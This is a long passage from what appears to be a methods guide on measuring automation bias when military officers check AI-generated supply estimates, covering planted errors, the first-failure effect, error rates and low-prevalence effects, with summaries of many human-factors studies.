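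This is probably because people judge a machine by their own abilities. If it misses something they can see at once, they assume it will also fail at anything harder. That assumption is reasonable for a human colleague but often wrong for a machine, which may fail at different things than a person would. An officer who sees the 240,000 litres error on the first page may then check the grid squares and the doctrine with unusual care, and challenge several correct claims. The experimenters have to remove that error before the experiment, because leaving it out of the analysis afterwards doesn't undo its effect on the other scores.

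### Measuring difficulty in a pilot

Experimenters are poor judges of how obvious their own errors are, because they know where to look. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), a study of when people use a decision aid, used separate "difficulty norming" experiments to measure how hard its mammograms and moving-dot displays were.

For a staff task, the pilot study needs three groups drawn from the same kind of officers as the main experiment. Informed checkers know that the AI estimate contains errors and try to find them within the normal time limit. Unaided officers get the packet without the estimate and work out the answers. Unwarned readers do the task exactly as the main participants will. The pilot study has to use the normal time limit because time pressure changes how people check. In an experiment that Mosier describes, pilots under time pressure searched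 less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers and 20 officers in each group:

| Planted error | Informed checkers who find it | Unaided officers who get it right | Unwarned readers who catch it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel use of 240,000 litres | 20 | 18 | 20 | Discard |
| Fuel use of 8,000 litres | 19 | 18 | 12 | Keep as easy |
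| B Company in grid square 4571 | 13 | 15 | 7 | Keep as medium |
| A real rule with "24 hours" changed to "48 hours" | 6 | 9 | 2 | Keep as hard |
| An invented rule with no paragraph number | 0 | 12 | 0 | Discard |

The basic rule is to discard errors that almost nobody or almost everybody finds, but it matters who is looking. Informed checkers must be able to find the error, but it may be excellent even if unwarned readers miss it. The false fire warning fooled virtually all the pilots, though they said they knew that they needed more evidence before shutting down an engine. However, when nearly everyone makes the mistake, it is hard to tell which pilots were more careful, or whether a change to the cockpit made matters worse.

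Unwarned readers are the better guide to whether an error is too obvious. Skitka's first study also included six events that the computer failed to announce. Students without the computer missed an average of only 0.18 of the six, while students with it missed 2.44. This difference is so convincing because the events were easy, yet an experimenter who discarded everything that unaided people handle well would have thrown them out.

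The unaided group also shows how much of the acceptance rate is due to the AI. In the table, five of the 20 unaided officers (25 per cent) got B Company's location wrong, perhaps because they used the older situation report. Suppose 40 per cent of officers in the main experiment accept the false location. If the five unaided officers gave that same location, 25 of those 40 percentage points might be mistakes that officers would have made without the AI.

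Twenty people per group is enough to identify very easy and very hard errors, but not to rank the errors finely. If none of 20 checkers finds an error, the true detection rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. If 13 find it, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. Such a pilot can therefore support two or three broad bands of difficulty at most. The experimenters should set the bands before the main experiment, using the informed checkers' results. If they instead sorted the errors by how often the main participants caught them, an error would count as "hard" simply because those participants often missed it.

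Researchers can then report a detection rate for each band. Suppose a checklist raises detection from 70 to 90 per cent for easy errors and leaves it at 20 per cent for hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises from 45 to 55 per cent, which looks like a modest general improvement. A commander would want to know that the checklist did not help officers detect the hard errors, which they were already most likely to miss.

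### Fluent prose and citations as cover

A failing autopilot eventually shows in how the aircraft flies, but a false sentence from a language model can read as smoothly as the true ones around it. Oliveira and colleagues had three researchers evaluate answers from four chatbots over three rounds in 2025. Some questions were about things that didn't exist, and Google's Gemini described an imaginary summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources on topics that such a summit might have covered. As the material became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers. Because the study had only three evaluators and used different tasks in every round, it describes this effect more than it measures it.

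In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured detection in a much larger experiment. Each of 800 online participants saw a picture and a short text describing a moral situation, along with a model's judgment and its reasoning. The researchers started with clean reasoning and planted an omission, a contradiction or a hallucination in some of it. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Participants answered yes for 69 per cent of the contradictions and 66 per cent of the hallucinations, but only 39 per cent of the omissions.

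They also answered yes for 15.5 per cent of the clean texts. In a pilot with a yes-or-no question, an error nobody can find may therefore score around 15 per cent instead of zero. Asking people to mark the false claim largely avoids this problem, though for an omission they would have to write down what is missing.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to mention, which would hardly make it an error. A missing warning about a closed bridge is less ambiguous, since the engineers' report is in the packet. Still, the low rate suggests that experimenters shouldn't assume a deleted warning is as easy to catch as a false number. They could make the omission easier to catch by putting the engineers' report next to the route map. They shouldn't avoid omissions altogether, because omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning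 that six models produced on their own.

Participants also reported errors less often when the text sounded more confident. They reported an error in 50 per cent of texts hedged with words such as "might" or "perhaps", 47 per cent of neutral ones and 41 per cent of confident ones. These averages seem to include texts without planted errors, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. Participants' stated trust hardly changed with the tone, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the effect.

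Testing planted errors on a language model is no substitute for piloting them with officers, because the model's success rate depends heavily on its instructions. Park and colleagues gave models the same texts and varied the instructions. The models detected 31 per cent of omissions when asked a general question, and 79 per cent when the instructions described the types of error. They detected 90 per cent when asked specifically about omissions, but then they also flagged half of the clean texts. A model might still help experimenters find contradictions that they introduced by accident.

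Citations can increase readers' trust even if they never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though less than when they were relevant. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

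Of the participants who saw citations, 42 per cent checked at least one, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 per cent. A "check" meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Those who checked also tended to trust the answer less, though they may have checked because they already doubted it. The experiment measured trust in answers that were not deliberately false, so it doesn't show that citations make people miss errors. An officer who signs an estimate may also check more than an online volunteer with a passing question.

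A citation can make a planted error easier to check, but it may also make officers less inclined to check it. If the estimate reads "B Company will require 8,000 litres (Annex F, Table 3)" and that table gives 24,000, the reference makes the claim look sound but also shows officers where to find the correct figure. The experimenters can test this by giving half the officers the same sentence without the reference and logging who opens the annex.

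Experimenters need to use the same style for true and false claims. If a model wrote the true claims in confident prose with references and the experimenters added the false ones in plainer language, an attentive officer could pick out the errors by their style without checking any figures.

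## Placing the first error

Suppose a logistics officer receives a short AI supply update every hour. The first dozen are correct. She checks each one against the source packet and begins to trust the tool. By the afternoon she opens fewer of the source tables, or opens them but barely reads them. Then an update puts B Company three kilometres from its real position, and she approves it. An hour later the convoy commander radios that the company isn't there. For the rest of the day she looks up every grid square.

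People often handle an aid's first error worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Lecture slides from NASA attribute it to surprise, because the operator doesn't expect the automation to fail. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automated agents, instead defines the effect as the first failure's strong influence on how people deal with the system afterwards. An experimenter should therefore measure separately whether an officer catches a planted false location and how she treats the advice that follows.

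An aid can surprise an officer in this way only once, so averaging the first error with the rest is misleading. Suppose officers accept 60 per cent of first errors and 20 per cent of later ones. The average acceptance rate will be 40 per cent in a study with two planted errors, 30 per cent with four and 25 per cent with eight, even though the officers behave identically in all three. None of these averages shows the 60 per cent rate, which a commander needs in order to know what happens when a trusted tool fails.

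### Early and late failures

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, planted one failure in a 30-minute session, in either the first or last ten minutes. One group did three flight simulation tasks at once: tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring. Another group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual task that required steady watching.

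Among the people doing all three flight tasks, more caught the failure when it came early than when it came late. The same was true among those doing the simple watching task. But the people who only monitored the engines did equally well whether the failure came early or late.

A participant who meets a late failure has seen more correct operation, but she has also been working longer. The drop in the simple watching task suggests that time alone explains part of the result. Participants who only monitored the engines performed steadily, which suggests that another 20 minutes of correct operation does little harm to performance when people have nothing else to do. People doing all three tasks were worse at catching the automation's failure than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control, so automation did make some difference. But each participant met only one failure, so the experiment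 can't show whether they would have handled another one better.

### Eighteen correct diagnoses and a wrong one

To measure the effect of an earlier failure, an experimenter has to compare people who have worked equally long but differ in whether the aid has already failed them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did this in the second of two experiments. In both, engineering students ran the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm signaled a fault, they had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. They could diagnose it by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

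The first experiment had 56 participants in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that named the fault and carried out the actions once the participant confirmed. The researchers told all three aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right throughout the practice trials and for the next 18 faults, over about two hours, before it gave a wrong diagnosis.

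Eighteen of the 42 aided participants (43 per cent) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. How much the aid did for them made no significant difference, although Rovira and colleagues (2007) had found that, in a command-and-control task, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a specific decision. In the manual group, 13 of 14 participants (92.9 per cent) identified the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore easy for trained people to diagnose, and most of the 18 would probably have got it right without the aid.

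Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to reject the diagnosis. The participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the essential ones, with no significant drop from block to block. This doesn't fit the usual explanation that people come to trust an aid and stop checking it.

Participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who followed it spent no more time than usual. The researchers had found no difference between the two groups in the earlier blocks, so viewing times gave no advance sign of who would miss the error.

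### Three routes to the same mistake

The second experiment had 88 participants, all using the most automated version of the aid. It varied how many correct diagnoses they saw (5 or 20) before a wrong one at the end, and whether the aid had also misdiagnosed their first fault. This made four groups of 22. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks of 30 minutes, so that nobody could guess when the session would end. The table shows how many people in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

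| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | No earlier error | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 6 of 22 (27.3 per cent) | 0 of 22 |
| **20** | 3 of 22 (13.6 per cent) | 2 of 22 (9.1 per cent) |

Overall, 9 of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Participants in the same row had worked for about the same time, so fatigue can't explain the gap. This is the most direct evidence here for a first-failure effect, but it rests on only 11 mistakes, and one more among those who had seen a failure would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Nearly all of the gap comes from the top row. After 20 correct diagnoses the count was three against two, so the benefit of having seen a failure may fade.

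The researchers had expected people to be more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. The length of the run had no significant effect, and in the raw numbers people followed the wrong diagnosis less often after the longer run. Perhaps five correct diagnoses, on top of the practice trials, were already enough to convince participants that the aid worked.

The share of people who followed their first wrong diagnosis was also about half that in the first experiment, although the task and the warning were much the same. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies of a similar task in which the shares were 21 and 75 per cent. Rates such as 43 or 20 per cent therefore apply to a particular first error, aid and training, and not to first failures in general.

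To find out why people followed the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had decided. They asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown, and then compared the answers with the log. The 11 people who made the mistake had reached it by three routes:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
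- Four had opened them all but couldn't report correctly what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower.
- One had opened them all, knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. He couldn't give a clear reason.

Poor memory doesn't explain why the four people looked at the readings without taking them in, because only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling them. The first four made a mistake like that of the airline pilots who remembered nonexistent evidence of an engine fire.

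The three routes call for different remedies. A shorter path to the annex might help an officer who never opened it, but it would do nothing for one who read the figure of 24,000 litres and preferred the AI's 8,000. A log of opened documents can't distinguish an officer who overruled the annex from one who opened it but didn't take in the figure. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to ask the officer, as soon as she signs, what was in the annex. She will then suspect that something was wrong with the update and read the next annex more carefully, so the question should come after the last error of the session.

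### Wrong advice and missing advice

The aid's first failure may be to give no advice rather than wrong advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of failure in another process-control simulation. Participants had several trials with a perfect aid, which made their diagnoses faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. Then the aid unexpectedly gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

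Wrong advice and missing advice both made participants slower and less accurate and increased their workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. The researchers attribute the effects of wrong advice to automation bias and those of missing advice to complacency.

Participants were split into separate groups because earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had mixed up the type of error with how much people expected it. Participants who had already met wrong advice would have been on their guard when the advice disappeared. A staff experiment that compares a false grid square with a missing bridge warning has the same problem. Each officer can meet only one of them as her first failure, so half the officers should get the false grid square first and half the missing warning.

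Omissions in a staff estimate could be harmful despite this result. When an aid gives no diagnosis, its user presumably notices and works out the answer herself. But an estimate that leaves out a closed bridge still has a route, a timetable and a fuel figure, and nothing in it shows that a warning is missing. Since readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues often missed omissions, a deleted warning could do as much damage as a false statement, or more.

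### How trust falls and recovers

Trust usually rises while an aid works and falls when it fails. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, a study of signals from automated vehicles to pedestrians, the average trust rating rose from 4.75 to 5.32 while the signals were correct. After malfunctions it fell to 4.04, below where it had started.

In the second capsule experiment, trust took much longer to recover than to fall. Participants who met a wrong diagnosis at the start still trusted the aid less after five correct ones. Their ratings rose slowly over the next ten and never reached those of participants who had seen no early failure. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single wrong one. When the aid failed again at the end, trust dropped considerably, but less than it had the first time.

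People who had met an early failure went on to open 97.4 per cent of the essential readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for people who hadn't, and this gap in checking lasted for the whole session even as their trust returned. An experimenter who used a trust questionnaire to decide whether officers had got over an error would therefore conclude too soon that they were back to normal. She also can't assume that, after a long run of correct advice, officers will react to another error as if it were their first.

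How much a failure reduces trust also depends on what came before it. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which a failure after a reliable period reduced trust significantly, while a failure after other failures had little effect. Trust began to rise during a long series of failures, probably because participants had got used to a faulty system.

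It is less clear whether an early failure reduces trust more than a late one. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself while they watched videos. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, either early or late in the drive. The researchers asked the drivers eight times during the drive how much they trusted the system. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not significant. These drivers had already done two drives with automation, one of which included slight swerves, so even the early group had some experience. The researchers had told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but the earlier drives may still have affected their trust.

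Previous studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues think this was partly because of how trust was measured. One study measured trust after the session and found late failures more damaging, perhaps because they were fresh in people's minds. Another added up trust ratings from during the session and found early failures more damaging, but its ratings ended before people who met a late failure had time to go through the full decline and recovery. Sanchez, using a simulated farm vehicle with a collision warning system, also found that recent errors lowered trust and estimates of reliability. The safest approach is to measure trust just before the error, soon after it and again at fixed intervals.

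In the driving experiment, trust recovered fully within one 15-minute drive, and drivers went back to their videos almost as quickly as they had looked up from them. In the capsule experiment, however, people kept checking. This may be because a driver can feel or see a hard swerve without having watched the road, whereas people find a wrong diagnosis only by looking for it. Staff work is closer to the capsule task in this respect.

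A correct run-in doesn't always raise trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block without errors and rose after participants had experienced failures, which surprised the researchers. One result doesn't overturn the others, but it is a reason to measure trust rather than assume it has risen.

### When to expect a first-failure effect

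The evidence for the effect is limited, as Sanchez noted in a 2006 review. He cited Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment in favour and one by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) against. He also reported Wickens and Xu's view that the size of the effect depends largely on what people hear about the system beforehand.

*Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000) gives some support to that view. Pilots in a simulator had to avoid another aircraft, using a display that predicted both flight paths. In one experiment the predictions were occasionally wrong, and the pilots knew how unreliable they were. The errors somewhat impaired performance, especially when the display predicted a more complicated conflict. But the pilots divided their attention fairly well between the predictions and the aircraft's actual position. If people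 already watch the raw data about as much as an aid's reliability warrants, the first bad prediction shouldn't surprise them much more than later ones.

But the capsule participants had also heard that their aid was imperfect, and up to half of a group still followed its first wrong diagnosis. A general warning may help less than knowing how unreliable the aid is, or the difference may be due to the task or the pilots' experience. These experiments varied too many things at once to show which explanation is right. Still, an officer who has used the same tool for months without trouble is more likely to accept an error than one who expects frequent mistakes.

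Participants also have to find out that the aid was wrong. In the capsule, a wrong repair left the warning light red, and the participant had to run the system by hand until she ordered the correct repair. Even people who accepted the first wrong diagnosis therefore learned of the error before they met another. Participants in staff experiments often get no such signal. An officer who signs for 8,000 litres may move on to the next update without ever hearing that the vehicles ran dry. The experimenter counts this as her first encounter with an error, but as far as she knows the tool has never made one.

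Without feedback, results for later errors can be hard to interpret. Suppose officers catch 60 per cent of errors while they trust the tool and 90 per cent once they know that it has failed. If the experimenter tells everyone about the first error, officers will catch 90 per cent of the next ones. If the experimenter tells no one, only the 60 per cent who caught the first error will know that the tool has failed. Officers will then catch 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent of the next errors. That figure is an average across two groups whose sizes depend on how easy the first error was to catch.

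An experiment can test whether knowing about the first error helps officers catch the next one by choosing half the officers at random and telling them about the first error, whether or not they caught it. This is fairer than comparing the officers who caught the first error with those who missed it, because those who caught it may have been more careful from the start and would then have done better on the next error anyway.

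The feedback has to identify the false claim. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, by Parakh and Feigh (2026), participants commanded five aircraft in a naval game. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend, and another how many to send to attack. The analysis covered 26 people, who each played six games. After a bad result, participants often could not tell which of their decisions had caused it. They tended to blame one of the two advisers, and so revised decisions that had little to do with the loss.

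An officer who hears only that the convoy failed might blame the route when the location was wrong, or blame the convoy commander and go on trusting the AI. A message explaining that B Company was in grid square 4271 and that the AI had used an outdated report makes these mistakes less likely, but it is also less realistic, since headquarters seldom get such a clear explanation. An experimenter who cares about realism could delay the message or make it vaguer for some officers, then ask them what they think went wrong.

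### Choosing the run-in and the position

The experimenter needs a run-in of correct advice before the first error. The capsule experiments suggest that it needn't be very long, since people were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. A pilot is a better guide to the length than either number. Experimenters can log how many source documents officers open for each update and how long they spend on them, then plant the first error once both measures have stopped falling. Even then, a run-in of a few hours stands in for months of use, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how this affected the strength of their results.

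Long run-ins also need a lot of error-free material. If an officer notices a mistake that nobody planted, it becomes the first failure she sees, and the planted error is no longer a surprise. Suppose thorough review leaves only 1 claim in 1,000 wrong. A run-in of 18 full estimates with 40 claims each contains 720 claims, and the chance that all of them are correct is about 49 per cent. Twenty short updates with five claims each contain 100 claims, which raises the chance to about 90 per cent. Short updates are therefore better, and they also let officers see the aid succeed many times in one afternoon.

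A single error near the end gives the cleanest measure of how people respond when a trusted tool fails. No earlier planted error has put the officers on their guard, and the experimenter can stop the session straight afterwards to ask what they saw. But each officer then provides only one result. If 20 out of 40 officers catch the error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent. The result also depends heavily on how obvious the error is. The experimenter can reduce this problem by preparing four errors of similar difficulty and giving each to ten officers. An unaided control group should work for the same length of time, so that the experimenter doesn't mistake the effects of fatigue for trust in the AI.

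Randomising the position of the first error shows whether the length of the run-in matters. The first error might come in update 4, 10 or 16, with each error appearing equally often in each place. Otherwise, if a hard error always came late, its low detection rate would look like an effect of the long run-in. Randomising also stops officers who have finished from telling their colleagues to watch out for the last update. However, it divides the sample, so with 90 officers each position gets 30, and a detection rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. An experiment of that size could detect a large effect of position but would probably miss a modest one.

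Planting several errors produces more results from each officer, which matters when officers are hard to recruit. An experimenter who does this should report the first error separately, and should decide to do so before seeing the data. For each later error, she should record how many errors the officer had already met, how many of those the officer had caught, and whether anybody had told the officer about the rest. In a single long document, officers may start with the annexes or jump to the fuel table, so the first error in the document may be the third one they reach. The log therefore has to show the order in which they read.

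Several errors are usually better for testing a remedy such as a checklist, as long as the results report the checklist's effect on the first error separately, because it might help officers who already doubt the tool and do nothing for those who still trust it. If officers see the tool fail during training, the main session can only measure how they treat a tool they have already seen fail.

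## Choosing how many errors to plant

Suppose an AI tool gets 2 per cent of its claims wrong. A supply estimate with 40 claims then contains 0.8 errors on average, so an officer would have to read about ten estimates to see eight errors, which takes nearly seven hours at 40 minutes each. If the experimenter makes 20 per cent of the claims false, a single estimate contains eight errors. But an officer who finds three of them on the first two pages will know that the tool is bad, and she will check the rest far more carefully than if it had been right for a month.

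A realistic error rate (the share of AI claims that are wrong) yields almost no data per person, while a high one changes the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. Participants pick up the rate quickly, even if nobody tells them. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave students in a flight simulator an alarm that missed some engine faults, and told them only that it was imperfect. After 20 minutes, students whose alarm caught 69 per cent of faults estimated its reliability at 67 per cent on average, and those whose alarm caught 94 per cent estimated it at 87 per cent.

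### Constant and varying reliability

The classic experiment on error rates is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions it did not correct. The routine corrected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions (14 out of 16) throughout for some people and 56.25 per cent (9 out of 16) throughout for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

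People using an automated routine with constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while people using one whose reliability kept changing caught 82 per cent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every failure, whatever the routine's reliability.

The average error rate can't explain the gap between 33 and 82 per cent. A routine that alternates between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent reliability averages about 72 per cent, which lies between the two constant levels. The routines differed in how their errors were scheduled. In a staff experiment, eight errors spread evenly over four estimates may therefore give a different result from eight bunched in the second and fourth. Experimenters should choose the schedule deliberately and report it along with the error rate.

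Other experiments suggest the rate matters too. May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when an aid was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes how Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 with 24 people and an eye tracker. This time, only the people whose aid had constant high reliability did worse than the rest. Those whose aid had constant low reliability did significantly better than that group, so constancy alone didn't seem to make people careless.

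The repeat had only 24 people in four groups, too few to settle the question. The scores for the reliable routine were also very coarse. It failed only twice in each ten-minute block, so someone who missed one failure scored 50 per cent. The less reliable routine failed seven times per block, so someone who missed one still scored 86 per cent.

Onnasch and colleagues tested a finer range of reliabilities in a version of the same simulator. They split 65 students into five equal groups, one without an alarm, and every group faced 48 engine faults in half an hour. They reported how many faults the alarm and the student caught between them. Subtracting the alarm's share gives a rough figure, shown in the last column, for how often students caught the faults the alarm missed. This assumes that students responded to every alarm. If they didn't, the true figures are somewhat higher.

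| Alarm reliability | Faults the alarm missed | Joint detection | Students' detection of missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | 73% | 73% of all faults |
| 68.75% | 15 of 48 | 91% | 70% |
| 75% | 12 of 48 | 92% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 6 of 48 | 93% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 3 of 48 | 96% | 33% |

With better alarms, the student and alarm together caught more faults, but the student caught fewer of the faults the alarm missed. A commander choosing between tools would want the joint figure, while an experimenter studying reliance needs the last column. Both trends are imprecise, because the differences in joint detection between the four alarms were not statistically significant and the 33 per cent is based on only 39 missed faults.

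All of these aids failed far more often than a tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), whose experiment Onnasch and colleagues summarise, tested aids closer to that rate. Their participants worked three sessions of about 100 minutes with aids that were 87, 98 and 99.7 per cent reliable. As reliability rose, people monitored less, missed more of the aid's failures and took longer to respond to them, and more time with the system didn't help.

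However, the effect of high, constant reliability can vary. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson gave participants information about the circumstances in which their aid tended to fail. These participants caught significantly more failures than people in earlier experiments who had no such information.

### How bad can the aid be?

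If too many claims are wrong, the experiment tests a tool that no headquarters should keep. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 22 studies of imperfect aids to find the point at which this happens. According to Onnasch and colleagues, the analysis showed that joint performance rose steadily with reliability, and that people did worse with the aid than without it when reliability was below about 70 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this threshold was 65 to 75 per cent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the threshold at around 75 per cent and noted that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

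In the table above, the alarm with 68.75 per cent reliability was much better than no alarm. This is consistent with the threshold, since 68.75 lies inside the interval. But students with this alarm spent more and more time looking at the gauges, as did those with no alarm. Their steering got worse over the half hour, while everyone else's improved. In an earlier simulation of drone control, which Onnasch and colleagues also describe, people with an alarm that was only 60 per cent reliable watched the relevant display more than people without an alarm, and still did worse.

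The threshold is a useful warning against planting errors in more than about 30 per cent of an aid's recommendations. The mammogram experiment, with 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, was at that limit. The threshold is less useful for long documents, because most of the evidence comes from aids that gave warnings about single events while people did something else. That evidence doesn't show whether a 40-claim estimate stops being worth having when four, eight or twelve of its claims are false.

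The kind of error matters as well as the number. Wickens and Colcombe distinguish between compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. False alerts mainly reduce compliance, and missed events mainly reduce reliance. An officer who keeps finding false warnings of closed bridges may start to ignore warnings, whereas one who keeps finding closed bridges that the AI failed to flag will start to read the engineers' reports. An experimenter who plants both kinds of error should report a separate rate for each.

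### What research on rare targets adds

In experiments that vary how often a target appears in a set of images, people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that people typically miss about 10 per cent of common targets, but 30 to 40 per cent or more of the same targets when they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners, who rarely encounter targets in their work, show the effect too.

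When targets become rare, people miss more of them mainly because they become less willing to report one. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings changes little. Suppose a screener catches 90 per cent of weapons and wrongly stops 10 per cent of harmless bags. If she demands stronger evidence before stopping a bag, she might catch only 65 per cent of weapons but stop just 1.5 per cent of harmless bags. Under the standard model, her ability is the same in both cases. An officer's detection rate could fall for the same reason when AI errors become rare, and an experimenter who didn't count false challenges would wrongly conclude that the officer had become worse at spotting errors.

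Attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of images and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

This may carry over only partly to staff work. In one respect, checking a supply estimate is more like reading an X-ray than watching an engine gauge. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older experiments on vigilance used signals that soon vanished, whereas a radiologist can study an image for as long as she likes. A false grid square also stays on the page. But a radiologist has the evidence in front of her and knows roughly what a tumour looks like, while a false grid square looks exactly like a true one and the proof that it is wrong is in another document. Officers can therefore miss the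 error because they never opened the situation report, which rarely happens in visual search, where the evidence is already in view.

Officers and screeners also differ in how much feedback they get. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, the reluctance largely disappeared in tasks such as spotting road hazards, and in some tasks where people sorted items into categories, they became more willing to report the rare kind. Officers seldom hear whether a claim they accepted was true, so they may not become as reluctant as a screener who gets constant feedback. But an officer who checks claims herself does get feedback, for example when she checks 50 grid squares and finds them all correct.

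It is also unclear what counts as rare in a document. If 2 per cent of claims are wrong at random, about 55 per cent of 40-claim estimates contain at least one error, compared with about 10 per cent of five-claim updates. An officer who counts documents with errors, rather than individual errors, will regard errors as common in the estimates and unusual in the updates, although the tool is equally accurate in both. It seems reasonable to expect officers to miss more errors when errors are rare, but not to assume that the effect is the same size as in baggage screening.

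*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. People then caught more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms. A staff experiment that makes 20 per cent of claims false and tells officers how they did may act as such a burst, making the officers unusually alert.

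### How often a challenge is justified

The error rate also affects what share of officers' challenges are justified, even if their skill stays the same. Suppose officers detect 60 per cent of false claims and wrongly challenge 10 per cent of true ones. If 200 out of 1,000 claims are false, they make 120 correct challenges and 80 wrong ones, so 60 per cent of their challenges are justified. If only 20 out of 1,000 are false, they make 12 correct challenges and 98 wrong ones, so about 11 per cent are justified.

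If each challenge takes 15 minutes to resolve, the officers spend 25 minutes for every error they correct in the first case and almost two hours and 20 minutes in the second. To keep 60 per cent of their challenges justified with the more accurate tool, they would have to challenge less than 1 per cent of true claims instead of 10 per cent. An experiment with a 20 per cent error rate therefore makes a suspicious officer look far more useful than she would be in a headquarters with a good tool.

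Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures, even though someone who divides her attention perfectly will still miss some. If an aid rarely fails and other work is pressing, it can be rational to check it rarely. To show that people are complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have checked and show that they checked less often.

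Bagheri and Jamieson tried to work out how often a person should look at each task in the flight simulator. They used a metronome to pace people's glances at each task and measured how performance fell as the glances became less frequent. They then scored each task from 0 for perfect performance to 1 for complete failure, and calculated how to divide one glance per second to minimise the total score. The best division gave 65 per cent of glances to steering, 23 per cent to the engine gauges and 12 per cent to fuel. A person should therefore look at the gauges about once every 4.3 seconds.

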